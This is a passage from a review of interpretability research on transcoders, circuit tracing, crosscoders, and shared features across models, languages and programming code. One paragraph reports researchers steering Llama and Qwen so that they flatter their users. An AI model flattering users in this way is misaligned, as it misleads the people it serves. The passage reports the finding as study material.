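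A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the model's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits, and common sparsity penalties favored this replacement. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but Ameisen and colleagues give an example of the same tendency. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in a single layer.

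This bias tends to hide intermediate steps, so it probably doesn't explain the Texas features. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because the transcoder could have compressed a longer chain into it.

### Tracing neurons and automating the labels

Other groups have since applied circuit tracing to open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, according to a review on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced influence between MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without using a transcoder. Because neurons are parts of the original model, this method has no reconstruction errors, but it still freezes attention.

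They first tested whether neurons can form small circuits, using sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Keeping about 200 neurons and setting the rest to their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. These circuits were about as small as ones built from SAE features. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoders, but had selected neurons by how active they were, not by how much they influenced the answer.

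For the Dallas question, the method picked out 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states, and changing any group except the one for "state" altered the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. The agreement between the two studies is impressive because they used different models and units of analysis. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand while trying to reproduce a known result, and most of the circuit remains unexplained.

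Labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, which limits most studies to a few examples. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) instead used a language model to group features based on short descriptions of each. They tested this on graphs of Gemma-2-2B answering 100 two-step questions about capitals, half involving US states and half countries. The labelling model found a group for the middle step in 97 of them, for about five cents per graph. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, which suggests that Gemma used them. This check was important because the labelling model had presumably learned that Dallas is in Texas, which might have biased it towards finding a Texas group. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Patel and colleagues also used the process to search 1,000 graphs for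 surprising behaviour. It selected ten for human review, and two proved interesting.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by which words in the prompt drove them and which answers they promoted. A language model then describes each group. For eight groups in the capitals circuit, these descriptions predicted the influence of the input words about as well as human labels did, with an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78. They predicted the effects on the answer better than the human labels did, at 0.81 against 0.65.

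### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation of a computation may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each compute XOR alone. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret the neurons as logical operations that fitted the activations. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

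Interventions did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps, so that swapping the neurons' states had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. Larger networks allowed more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once allowed fewer. The result for multiple tasks gives some reason to hope that the problem is less severe in language models, which perform many tasks, but nobody has shown that it is.

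In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in the language model GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coat to", where the answer is "Anna". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total. Both were right every time, although they shared only 96 connections. As the researchers found more circuits, up to 20, the set of connections shared by all of them kept shrinking. One circuit had just three connections, and none was essential, because the researchers could still find another good circuit after removing any of them.

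Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup heads, which take over only after damage. They argue that the different circuits coexist while the model runs normally. Their evidence for this is less convincing than their evidence that many circuits can do the task. Setting 96% of the connections to zero is far from normal operation, and a circuit counts as correct if it merely ranks the right name above the wrong one. When they removed only the first circuit, about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained, yet accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit doesn't work when the rest of the model is active. The search also favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task, which partly explains the drop.

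Attribution graphs partly avoid this problem because they break down the influences in a complete run of the model instead of isolating a small part that works alone. The same graph can show several routes to an answer, as with Dallas, and Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes on almost every prompt. But the graph still depends on the units researchers choose, and a transcoder and a set of neurons will divide the same computation differently. It is therefore safer to claim that a step through Texas helps cause the answer than to claim to have found *the* circuit for state capitals.

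Méloux and colleagues point out that this may be enough to predict or control a model. Disagreement between repeated searches is a bigger problem for comparing models. As with SAEs, a mismatch between two networks means little if searches within a single network disagree just as much.

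## The same features in separately trained networks

The simplest comparisons between networks use neurons, because their activations can be recorded directly. Features have to be searched for, and the search is unreliable enough that it can make two networks seem to differ when they don't. To compare neurons, researchers run both networks on the same inputs, record every neuron's activations, and look for pairs of neurons, one from each network, whose activations rise and fall together.

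### From curve detectors to Rosetta Neurons

The first evidence came from image models. Neurons tuned to edges at particular angles are common in the early layers of image networks of many designs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) cites later studies confirming that the curve and boundary detectors described in *Zoom In* recur across vision models. But it also cites a study that found very low similarity between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Another study it cites found that such networks learned the same subspaces, but that their individual neurons pointed in different directions within them.

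*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Amil Dravid and colleagues, describes a search for matching units across eight vision models. Three generate images and five analyse them, and they had been trained with labels, with captions or on images alone. The researchers generated 1,600 images with one generator, ran an analysing model on them, and correlated the two models' units across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. They then looked for units in the generator that had a partner in every analysing model, and merged near-duplicates. This typically left about 50 shared concepts, such as heads, hands, outlines, shading and the colour red.

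Because correlated units may still detect different things, the researchers generated new images to activate one matched pair at a time. The images for one pair showed that the shared concept was the colour red rather than hats. The researchers also adjusted the input to a generator of cat images until its matched units had the same pattern of activity as their counterparts in an image-analysing model shown a photograph of a dog. The generator produced a cat in the dog's pose, so the matched units carried similar information about where parts of the animal were.

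### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 language models that had the same architecture and training data but different random starts. The shared architecture and data favour agreement. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most with it across 100 million tokens.

Even a random direction in a layer may respond to common patterns in text, so the researchers repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other copies, and computed

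excess = average over the four copies of (best match − best match after mixing)

A neuron counted as universal if its excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

Most of these neurons had a clear meaning. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters each had their own neuron. Others responded to a comma just before the current token, to position in the text, to negation, or to topics such as medicine or places in Canada. Some were easier to understand by their effects. One raised the probability of numbers that could be years, and another lowered the probability of an opening bracket. A neuron in the last layer barely affected which token the model preferred, but fixing it at higher values made the model less certain overall.

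*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that universal neurons appeared early and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them raised the loss significantly, so the models use them.

The share depends heavily on the definition. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, count two neurons as a match if each is the other's closest partner, with no minimum correlation. They compared pairs of Pythia models that had different random starts but had seen the same amount of text:

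| Pythia model | Neurons | Matched neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

By this rule, 8.6% of neurons in the 160-million-parameter model are shared, almost seven times the figure Gurnee and colleagues found with a stricter test and more models. Few of the matches are due to chance. Before training, the two largest pairs of networks had about 100 matches each. When the researchers shuffled one trained network's activations so that they no longer lined up with the same text, between 20 and 100 matches remained.

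Dravid and colleagues found the same trend when they compared models from different developers, using Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models of up to about 30 billion parameters. The trend also held for vision models of up to 5 billion parameters. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give four times as many matches, so the fraction of neurons that match falls by 60%.

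In larger models, the shared neurons were also more selective, and more of them responded to specialised material such as code and mathematics. One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B distinguished JavaScript functions from functions in other programming languages almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. An unshared neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model in which features compete for neurons. The most useful features each get a nearly dedicated neuron, and each network mixes the others in its own way. This assumes superposition among neurons, which Cammarata's work has put in doubt. Even neurons that each represent one feature could fail to match if two networks divide a subject differently. For example, one network might have a single neuron for all curves, and the other might have ten for different angles. A low share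 of matched neurons therefore doesn't show that the networks represent different things.

### Matching learned features

Researchers can also compare networks using the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reviews several ways of pairing these latents. Within one network, researchers can compare the latents' directions. The coordinates of different networks don't correspond, so to compare across networks, researchers usually pair latents that are active on the same tokens.

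Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each latent in one model with its most correlated latent in another. They discarded latents for punctuation and spaces, and kept only pairs whose five most strongly activating tokens had a keyword in common. They then tested whether latents with similar directions in one model had partners with similar directions in the other. In the middle layers, the agreement was much higher than for random pairings of the same latents. This is evidence that the models arrange the features that survived the filters in similar ways, but it doesn't measure what fraction of all their features they share.

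The method also needs models that divide text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues compared closely related models, such as two generations of Google's Gemma. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared less similar designs, a transformer and Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Most features were similar, and Mamba had a circuit for continuing repeated patterns much like the one in transformers. One difference was that Mamba wrote information about a token into its state one position late.

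Any comparison of networks that uses sparse autoencoders is limited by their instability. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, pairs of dictionaries trained on different texts shared only 26% to 59% of their features.

### One dictionary for several networks

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one set of latents for two networks together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. If x₁ and x₂ are the two networks' activations on the same text, the crosscoder computes

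z = ReLU(A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + a)

x̂₁ = D₁z + d₁

x̂₂ = D₂z + d₂

Each latent has one strength but two output directions, one for each network. Researchers usually judge whether it is shared from the lengths of these directions:

relative length = length in network 1 / (length in network 1 + length in network 2)

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 or 0 suggests one that belongs to a single network.

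These values are biased because training itself makes shared latents more likely. Suppose a crosscoder has room for one more latent. One candidate would reduce the error by 3 in each of the two networks, and another would reduce it by 5 in only one. Training would tend to produce the first because it reduces the total error by 6, even though the second would reduce the error more in the one network it applies to.

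In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) confirmed this bias on artificial data, where they knew which features the networks shared. Crosscoders consistently learned features exclusive to one network later than shared ones. On real models, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative length of 0.89, so they still helped to reconstruct the other model's activations.

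*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the opposite error also occurs, because the original sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it. The paper recommends keeping a fixed average number of the strongest latents instead. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that supposedly exclusive latents tend to be active often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, uses a check that would also help here. It trains a second crosscoder on shuffled data with no systematic difference between conditions, and accepts a result only if the real crosscoder finds at least twice as many condition-specific features as the second one.

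Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, matching their activations at points where both had read the same text. They reserved 5% of the dictionary's latents for each model so that training could not turn those latents into shared ones. The researchers chose this percentage, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ.

Their best evidence for shared features came from an intervention. They took a direction that made Llama flatter its users, found the shared latents closest to it, and combined those latents' Qwen directions into a new vector. Adding this vector to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users in much the same way. They had not given the crosscoder the original direction, and none of its latents closely matched that direction.

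Some reserved latents also revealed differences between the models, though most showed no meaningful difference in behaviour. One in Qwen controlled whether the model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, and it appeared in every training run. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four of five. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that the other model may still have the concept behind an exclusive latent, even though it has no matching direction.

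### How much sharing the training creates

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea of a common dictionary to several vision models. At each training step, one model's activations determine the latents, and each model's decoder must reconstruct the activations of its own model from them. This training favors latents that are useful for all the models, so finding such latents is partly a result of the method.

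In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to separate the two. They trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents on four models from different developers, each with roughly one billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. During training, they often selected the active latents jointly across the models, and they also trained each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations. For the tests, they selected the latents for each model separately.

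The same 10,776 latents were active on at least 0.1% of tokens in all four models. Another 1,650 met that threshold in two or three models, and 1,144 in only one. About 79% of the latents that met it in any model met it in all four. Few of these latents simply detected one word, since the most common token typically accounted for only about six of a latent's 50 strongest activations.

For a typical latent, 37 of the 50 places where it was strongest in one model were also among the top 50 in another. When the researchers trained separate autoencoders and matched their latents afterwards, the figure was 15. Chance alone would give a figure close to zero. The 15 probably understates the agreement, because separate autoencoders differ even when trained on the same network, and the 37 probably overstates it, because training rewarded agreement. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing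 the requirement to reconstruct the other models cut the number of top-50 places that all four models shared from 20 to 10.

Ognev and colleagues also trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. This reconstructed the fourth model's activations almost as well as an autoencoder trained for that model alone. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a dictionary trained on four models, using adapters to convert their activations to a common format. Any two models shared about 24 of the 32 active latents, and the overlap was just as high with an OLMo model that the dictionary had not been trained on.

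These results show that the same properties are easy to extract from each model. But a fitted encoder, like a probe, can find information that the model doesn't use. When Ognev and colleagues scored how each latent affected the models' outputs, the scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Descriptions of what activated a latent carried over from one model to another much better. The models therefore seem more similar in what they represent than in how they use it.

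### Overlapping training data

Agreement between networks is weaker evidence of a general tendency if they learned from the same examples. Six of the eight models in *Rosetta Neurons* were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They could share a detector because it is useful for vision in general or because ImageNet contains many similar pictures.

The comparisons between language models have the same problem. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and OPT's training data included parts of it. Dravid and colleagues also used text from the Pile to match neurons. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same public web text. Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary only on English educational pages, though their measures of sharing barely changed when they tested it on Wikipedia.

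Models can also be related more directly, when one is built on another. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen, and then a second one when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. But DeepSeek built the latter on a Qwen3-8B model, so the second finding is not an independent replication of the first.

Low agreement is more informative here because the copies of GPT-2 had the same architecture and training data. Only a few per cent of their neurons passed the test, so identical data is evidently not enough for features to appear in the same neurons across networks, even when the features recur.

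## Shared features inside one network: human languages, images and program code

Researchers can also test whether a single network uses the same features for different kinds of input, such as a sentence and its translation or a photograph and its caption. This is easier to study than agreement between networks, because researchers don't have to match two sets of neurons or latents. Shared features are also less surprising within one network, because every input passes through the same weights, and representing a concept once takes up less of the network than representing it separately for each language. Finding them therefore doesn't show that separate networks would converge, but it does show which kinds of input a network can learn to represent alike despite their differences.

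### One circuit in three languages

Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it does this and found that the three attribution graphs had the same outline. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word for "large". Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three pruned graphs. Because they cover only features already grouped as multilingual, these counts don't measure how much of the whole model the languages share.

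The researchers could change the task, the word and the language separately by replacing features inside the model. When they replaced the "opposite" features in each of the three prompts with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, although the new features had to be about four times as strong as normal. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features, again from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. How the "opposite" features work remains unexplained, because they seem to act by changing where the model attends, which the graphs don't show.

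To find out how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active on paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, with translations written by Claude. They measured

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either

If two translations of a paragraph each activate 100 features and have 50 in common, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. For comparison, Anthropic also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. Haiku also shared more features than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, and Anthropic puts its proportion of shared features at more than twice the smaller model's. This suggests that sharing grows with scale, but two models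 are too few to establish a trend, and each needed its own transcoder, which could account for part of the difference.

English still has a special role in Haiku. The multilingual features for largeness have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) also finds that the choice of language happens late, through a small set of features in the final layers that identify the language from information in the first layers. In that study, changing these features could replace one output language with another.

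### Neurons and features for both pictures and words

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match images with captions. One neuron responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of the character, a picture of a spider and an image of the written word "spider". In its summary of the work, OpenAI compares this neuron to one in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her name.

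All the inputs to the Spider-Man neuron were images, including images of the written word. CLIP processes captions in a separate network with its own neurons. The result therefore shows that the image network had learned to recognize a written word and associate it with the thing it names, but not that images and ordinary text activate the same neuron.

The shared neurons affect CLIP's decisions, sometimes causing mistakes. A neuron for finance responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. This result is useful evidence because the researchers' other methods were similar to those that led people to misread the cat-and-car neuron. Not everything CLIP can recognise has its own neuron. CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron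 and suspected that the information lay along a direction or in a more complicated structure.

Claude 3 Sonnet is a clearer case of sharing between pictures and text, because the same residual stream carries both. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders for this model on text alone, but the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of the bridge. On average, it was the most active latent on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. The autoencoders' training can't have created the link to images, since it included none, but Sonnet itself had learned from both images and text.

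The researchers chose this latent partly because it was easy to interpret, and they didn't measure what share of all latents respond to images. It also activates more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside reader's notes, objects that naming a latent after its strongest examples creates too much confidence in the label, because most of the text that activates this one has nothing to do with the bridge. When pictures and text both activate the latent only weakly, they may therefore share a much vaguer concept than the label suggests.

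### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these findings follow a general pattern, in which a model's early layers convert different kinds of input into a shared space, its middle layers work in that space, and its last layers convert the result into the required form. If so, inputs with similar meanings should be close together in the middle layers, whatever their language or format. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the human brain combines information from different senses.

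The hypothesis makes two predictions that the researchers could test. Let A be a Chinese sentence, B its English translation and C an unrelated English sentence. If h is the model's vector for a sentence at some middle layer, then

cos(h(A), h(B)) > cos(h(A), h(C))

The comparison with C is needed because vectors in the same layer can have a high cosine similarity even when their inputs have little in common. The other prediction is that if one reads a middle layer with the logit lens, as if it were the last layer, the next word should appear in the model's dominant language, usually English, before it appears in the language of the text.

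Four language models passed the similarity test on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. In Llama 3, an English-dominant model, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next Chinese word a higher probability than the word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. Baichuan 2, a Chinese-dominant model, showed the reverse, with English text producing middle-layer vectors closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, had no dominant language in its middle layers, where the lens mostly returned meaningless symbols. It still gave translations similar vectors, so a shared space doesn't have to be an English one.

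Two inputs can pass the similarity test just because they contain the same words. To control for this, Wu and colleagues compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with true and false formal descriptions of who did what. They made the false description by swapping Eleanor and Evelyn in the true one, so both contained the same words. In most of the models, the true description was closer to the sentence than the false one was, but BLOOM did little better than chance.

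They also intervened to check that models use the shared space:

- For text, they added the difference between a model's vectors for "Good" and "Bad" while it continued Spanish or Chinese passages. This changed the sentiment about as effectively as using the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words.
- For arithmetic, they subtracted "three" and added "two" as a model was about to complete "4=1+3". At the best strength, in more than 90% of such cases the model wrote the smaller number and then corrected the sum, as in "4=1+2+1".
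- For images, they showed the model Chameleon two colours, replaced its vectors for one with a vector built from the English name of a third colour, and asked which colours it saw. In up to about 80% of cases it named the new colour and also the one they hadn't altered, so the intervention hadn't simply made it repeat a word.

The arithmetic result is especially informative because the word "two" can't account for the "+1" by itself. The image test was much smaller, with 48 combinations of four colours, because Chameleon couldn't reliably recognise others. These models had learned from images and text together, so the results don't show whether a vision model and a language model trained separately would develop a common space.

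### Features for bugs and for functions

Program code is a useful addition to these comparisons because a program has an exact meaning. Two programs in different languages can do precisely the same thing, and anyone can check this by running them.

Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". One latent became active at the mistake. It was also active on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, which looks very different, but not on "turn rihgt" in English directions. It also responded to coding errors other than misspellings, such as dividing by zero, passing text to a function that needs a number, and writing past the end of an array.

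Steering the latent changed Sonnet's output. When the researchers gave the model correct code and set the latent to three times its usual maximum, it produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they gave it faulty code and made the latent strongly negative, it gave the output that a working version would have produced. With a small change to the prompt, it also rewrote the function correctly, although this depended on the exact wording.

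A second latent tracked functions that add. It was active on the name "bar" if the program had defined "bar" to add two numbers, and inactive if "bar" multiplied them. It was also active when "bar" only called another function, "foo", that did the adding. In that case the definition of "bar" contains no plus sign and the names are meaningless, so the model must have carried the information over from "foo". When the researchers activated this latent on a function that multiplies, Sonnet gave 3 instead of 2 as the result for the inputs 1 and 2, and described the function as returning a sum.

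Templeton and colleagues also report latents that respond both to code with security flaws and to general discussion of such flaws in prose. These examples, selected from millions of latents, don't show how many of Sonnet's features for code are specific to one programming language.

### English words inside programs

Wu and colleagues also tested code, but couldn't fully apply their similarity test because it requires pairs of inputs with the same meaning, and part of a line of Python has no obvious English translation. They considered pairing functions with descriptions of what they do, but found the correspondence often too abstract and inexact to produce similar vectors. This gap is important because a program paired with its description is the closest equivalent to a picture paired with its caption.

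They relied on the logit lens instead. In a Python list such as [1.0, 2.0, 3.0], English would often put "and" where Python has a comma. At 6,923 commas in lists, the middle layers of Llama 2 gave "and" a higher probability than "or", "not" or the token that actually came next. The lens also showed the role of a function's argument before its value. Python's "range" function, for example, can take a start and an end, and the middle layers were closer to words such as "start" and "end" than to the numbers or variables that the program then used.

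To test whether this affects what the model writes, the researchers took 159 places where a program calls "range" with only an end, and added the difference between the output vectors for "start" and "end" at the opening bracket. In up to 67% of cases, Llama 2 then wrote a call with two arguments, starting from zero. So a direction defined by English words can change how the model writes Python. But people often explain "range" in terms of a start and an end, so the model could have learned the connection from text about Python. The experiment shows that English and Python are linked inside Llama 2, but not that the link would form without such text in the training data.

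Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, extended this work to several programming languages. They had two models, CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, translate code between every pair of seven languages. At each layer, they used the logit lens to list the ten most likely tokens, and checked whether these were English words or keywords from any of 22 programming languages. Both kinds of word became much more probable about halfway through the network, and were at first more probable than the correct next token. Their probability then fell as the correct token's rose.

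In one example, CodeLlama was translating a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots. Words such as "interval", "range" and "until" appeared in the middle layers. These words describe what the dots mean. None is a keyword in Java or Rust, but some are keywords in other languages. Across programming languages, keywords from the output language appeared most, followed by those from C++ and C#. That ranking may be weak evidence about concepts, since C++ and C# have some of the longest keyword lists and so more chances to match. Many keywords are also English words, so it is hard to tell whether a model is drawing on English, another programming language or both.

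### What programming languages share

Kargaran and colleagues also measured how similarly the models represent equivalent programs. They used 581 pieces of code, each available in all seven languages, and calculated

alignment = share of pieces whose translation is closer than any non-matching piece

Scores rose through most of the network and averaged about 0.9 just before the final layer. C# aligned best with the other languages overall, while Python aligned less well. The code came from a website that keeps the same structure and variable names in every version of a program, so matching versions shared many words. A model could have placed them close together without representing what the program does. Wu and colleagues controlled for this in ordinary sentences by swapping names, but this test had no equivalent control.

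Another part of the study looked for neurons that belong to one language. For each neuron, the researchers measured how often it was active on English and on each of 11 programming languages, then scaled the 12 frequencies so that they added up to 1. If p₁ to p₁₂ are the results, the neuron's entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₂ log p₁₂)

A neuron that is active equally often in all 12 languages has an entropy of log 12, about 2.48, and one active in only one language has an entropy of zero. The researchers chose low-entropy neurons for each language, switched them off and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in every language.

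In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the neurons selected for one language usually harmed that language more than the others. The difference was smaller for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. In CodeLlama 7B, only English had neurons whose removal clearly affected it more than other languages. Kargaran and colleagues infer that CodeLlama's neurons for programming are highly shared, possibly because most of its later training was on code. That is plausible, but which neurons the search finds depends heavily on its thresholds, and other neurons may compensate for the ones removed, so failing to find neurons specific to Java doesn't prove that Java uses the same ones as C#.

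*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports some neurons specialised for one programming language and others important for writing code in general. It identifies these neurons by both their activity and their effect on the model's loss. The pattern of specialisation reflects the family relationships among programming languages. The middle layers represent concepts independently of the programming language, much as Haiku's middle layers do for English, French and Chinese.

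*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two separately trained models, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, on Python and Rust. Within each model, nearly all of the seven pairs of equivalent Python and Rust constructs shared some neurons. The two models were moderately similar in which concepts had dedicated circuits, with a rank correlation of about 0.65, but not in where those circuits were or how they worked. This fits the results from modular addition, where retrained networks learned the same kind of feature but differed in the details. Both models had learned from a great deal of code and text, though, and two models are too few for a general conclusion.

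### Tracking the state of a program

A model could give similar programs similar vectors only because the programs look alike. Stronger evidence that it represents what a program does would be information inside the model about the program's state, the values that change as the program runs. Jin and Rinard (2023) tested for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, controlling all the training data.

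The researchers used a version of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, with commands to move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each training example showed five starting grids, the five grids that result from running the program, and then the program, but never the states in between. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict this text, and after training it could write a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of starting and final grids.

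As the transformer wrote each program, the researchers recorded its activations after every command and trained probes on them to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe scored 63.2%, averaged over the three properties, and a two-layer MLP scored 82.3%. The scores rose during the second half of training, closely matching the rise in the share of correct programs.

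The probe might have calculated the robot's direction itself, even if the transformer never represented it. If the activations contained only the starting grid and the commands so far, a powerful enough probe could learn what "turn right" means from its training examples and calculate the direction. Hewitt and Liang's control, in which a probe has to learn random labels, doesn't rule this out, because random labels also destroy the structure that would let a probe calculate the answer.

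Jin and Rinard therefore changed the meanings of the commands while keeping the programs and activations the same. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. If the robot starts facing north, the program "move, turn right, move" normally takes it one square north and one east, but with the meanings swapped it takes it one square north and one west. In the other version, every command had a new meaning, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They worked out the states the programs would produce under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict those states from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones.

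| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, which suggests that the transformer had represented something about the original states. The swapped version is a demanding comparison because reflecting the old path often gives the new one. But the two-layer probe's score fell by only 1.7 points in that version and by 6.2 points when every command changed, so most of its original 82.3% could have come from the probe's own computation. The final grids in the prompt could also explain the gap. They show where the robot ends up under the original meanings, so a probe could use them to guess the original states, but they would help much less with the new ones.

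The evidence that the transformer plans ahead is weaker. The two-layer probe predicted the state two commands later with 77.3% accuracy, but knowing the current state exactly and guessing that it won't change would score 75.6%. One command ahead, the probe did worse than this guess. Jin and Rinard didn't edit the represented state to see whether the program changed. They cite a study by Li and colleagues that made such edits in a transformer trained on Othello games and found that its later moves fitted the edited board.

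An earlier study of CodeBERT, a model trained on real code, was more negative. In *Probing Semantic Grounding in Language Models of Code with Representational Similarity Analysis*, Naik, Patil and colleagues (2022) compared how the model arranged programs with how the programs relate in meaning, and concluded that its training had mostly captured patterns in the form of the code. Its representations reflected meaning better when it received a natural-language description along with the code. Despite the overall result, CodeBERT could reliably distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

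### Why code is a weak test of convergence

Code is text, so it overlaps with ordinary language, whereas a network that classifies photographs and one that predicts text can have entirely separate inputs. Language models divide code into the same tokens as prose. Programmers also write comments in English, choose names such as "total_price", and use keywords such as "if", "while" and "return". If a network represents a function called "sort_names" and the phrase "sort the names" similarly, it may be responding to the words they share.

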